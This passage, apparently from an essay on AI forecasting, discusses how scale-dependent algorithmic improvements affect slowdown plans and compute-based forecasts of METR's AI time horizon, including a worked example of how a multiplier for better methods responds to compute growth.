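Scale dependence also affects the reverse approach of slowing research while allowing larger runs. Forethought describes one such plan, AI 2040, in which training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while methods improved more slowly. Forethought doubts that this would work, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice. If transformers had not yet been invented, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's training scale. Preventing researchers from finding such a method would become harder each year.

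### Forecasts that use one factor for all scales

Many forecasts multiply training compute by a single measure of how good the methods are, which is the same for runs of every size. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses such a model to predict METR's time horizon. This is the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the model, better methods come from experiments, and the number of experiments depends on compute. A slowdown in compute therefore slows progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

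They predict that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they estimate that AI agents will complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as past trends would imply. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is about seven years.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both, as expected if methods improve equally at every scale. But both families are modern transformers, so the result is only weak evidence about larger changes in method.

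Scale dependence would not necessarily make this forecast wrong. If the multiplier grows as a fixed power of compute, it adds an effect proportional to compute growth. The forecast estimates the ratio of time horizon growth to compute growth from past data, so that ratio already includes the effect. The forecast would be wrong if future methods were more or less sensitive to compute than past ones.

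Forecasts that assume steady progress per year are more vulnerable to a slowdown in compute growth. Suppose new ideas at fixed compute raise the multiplier 1.3-fold per year and its sensitivity to compute is 0.35. If compute grows 4.1-fold per year, the multiplier grows 2.1-fold. If compute only doubled each year, the multiplier would grow 1.7-fold, and if compute stopped growing, 1.3-fold. A forecast that kept assuming the original growth rate after compute stopped growing would overestimate the multiplier by a factor of about 12 after five years.
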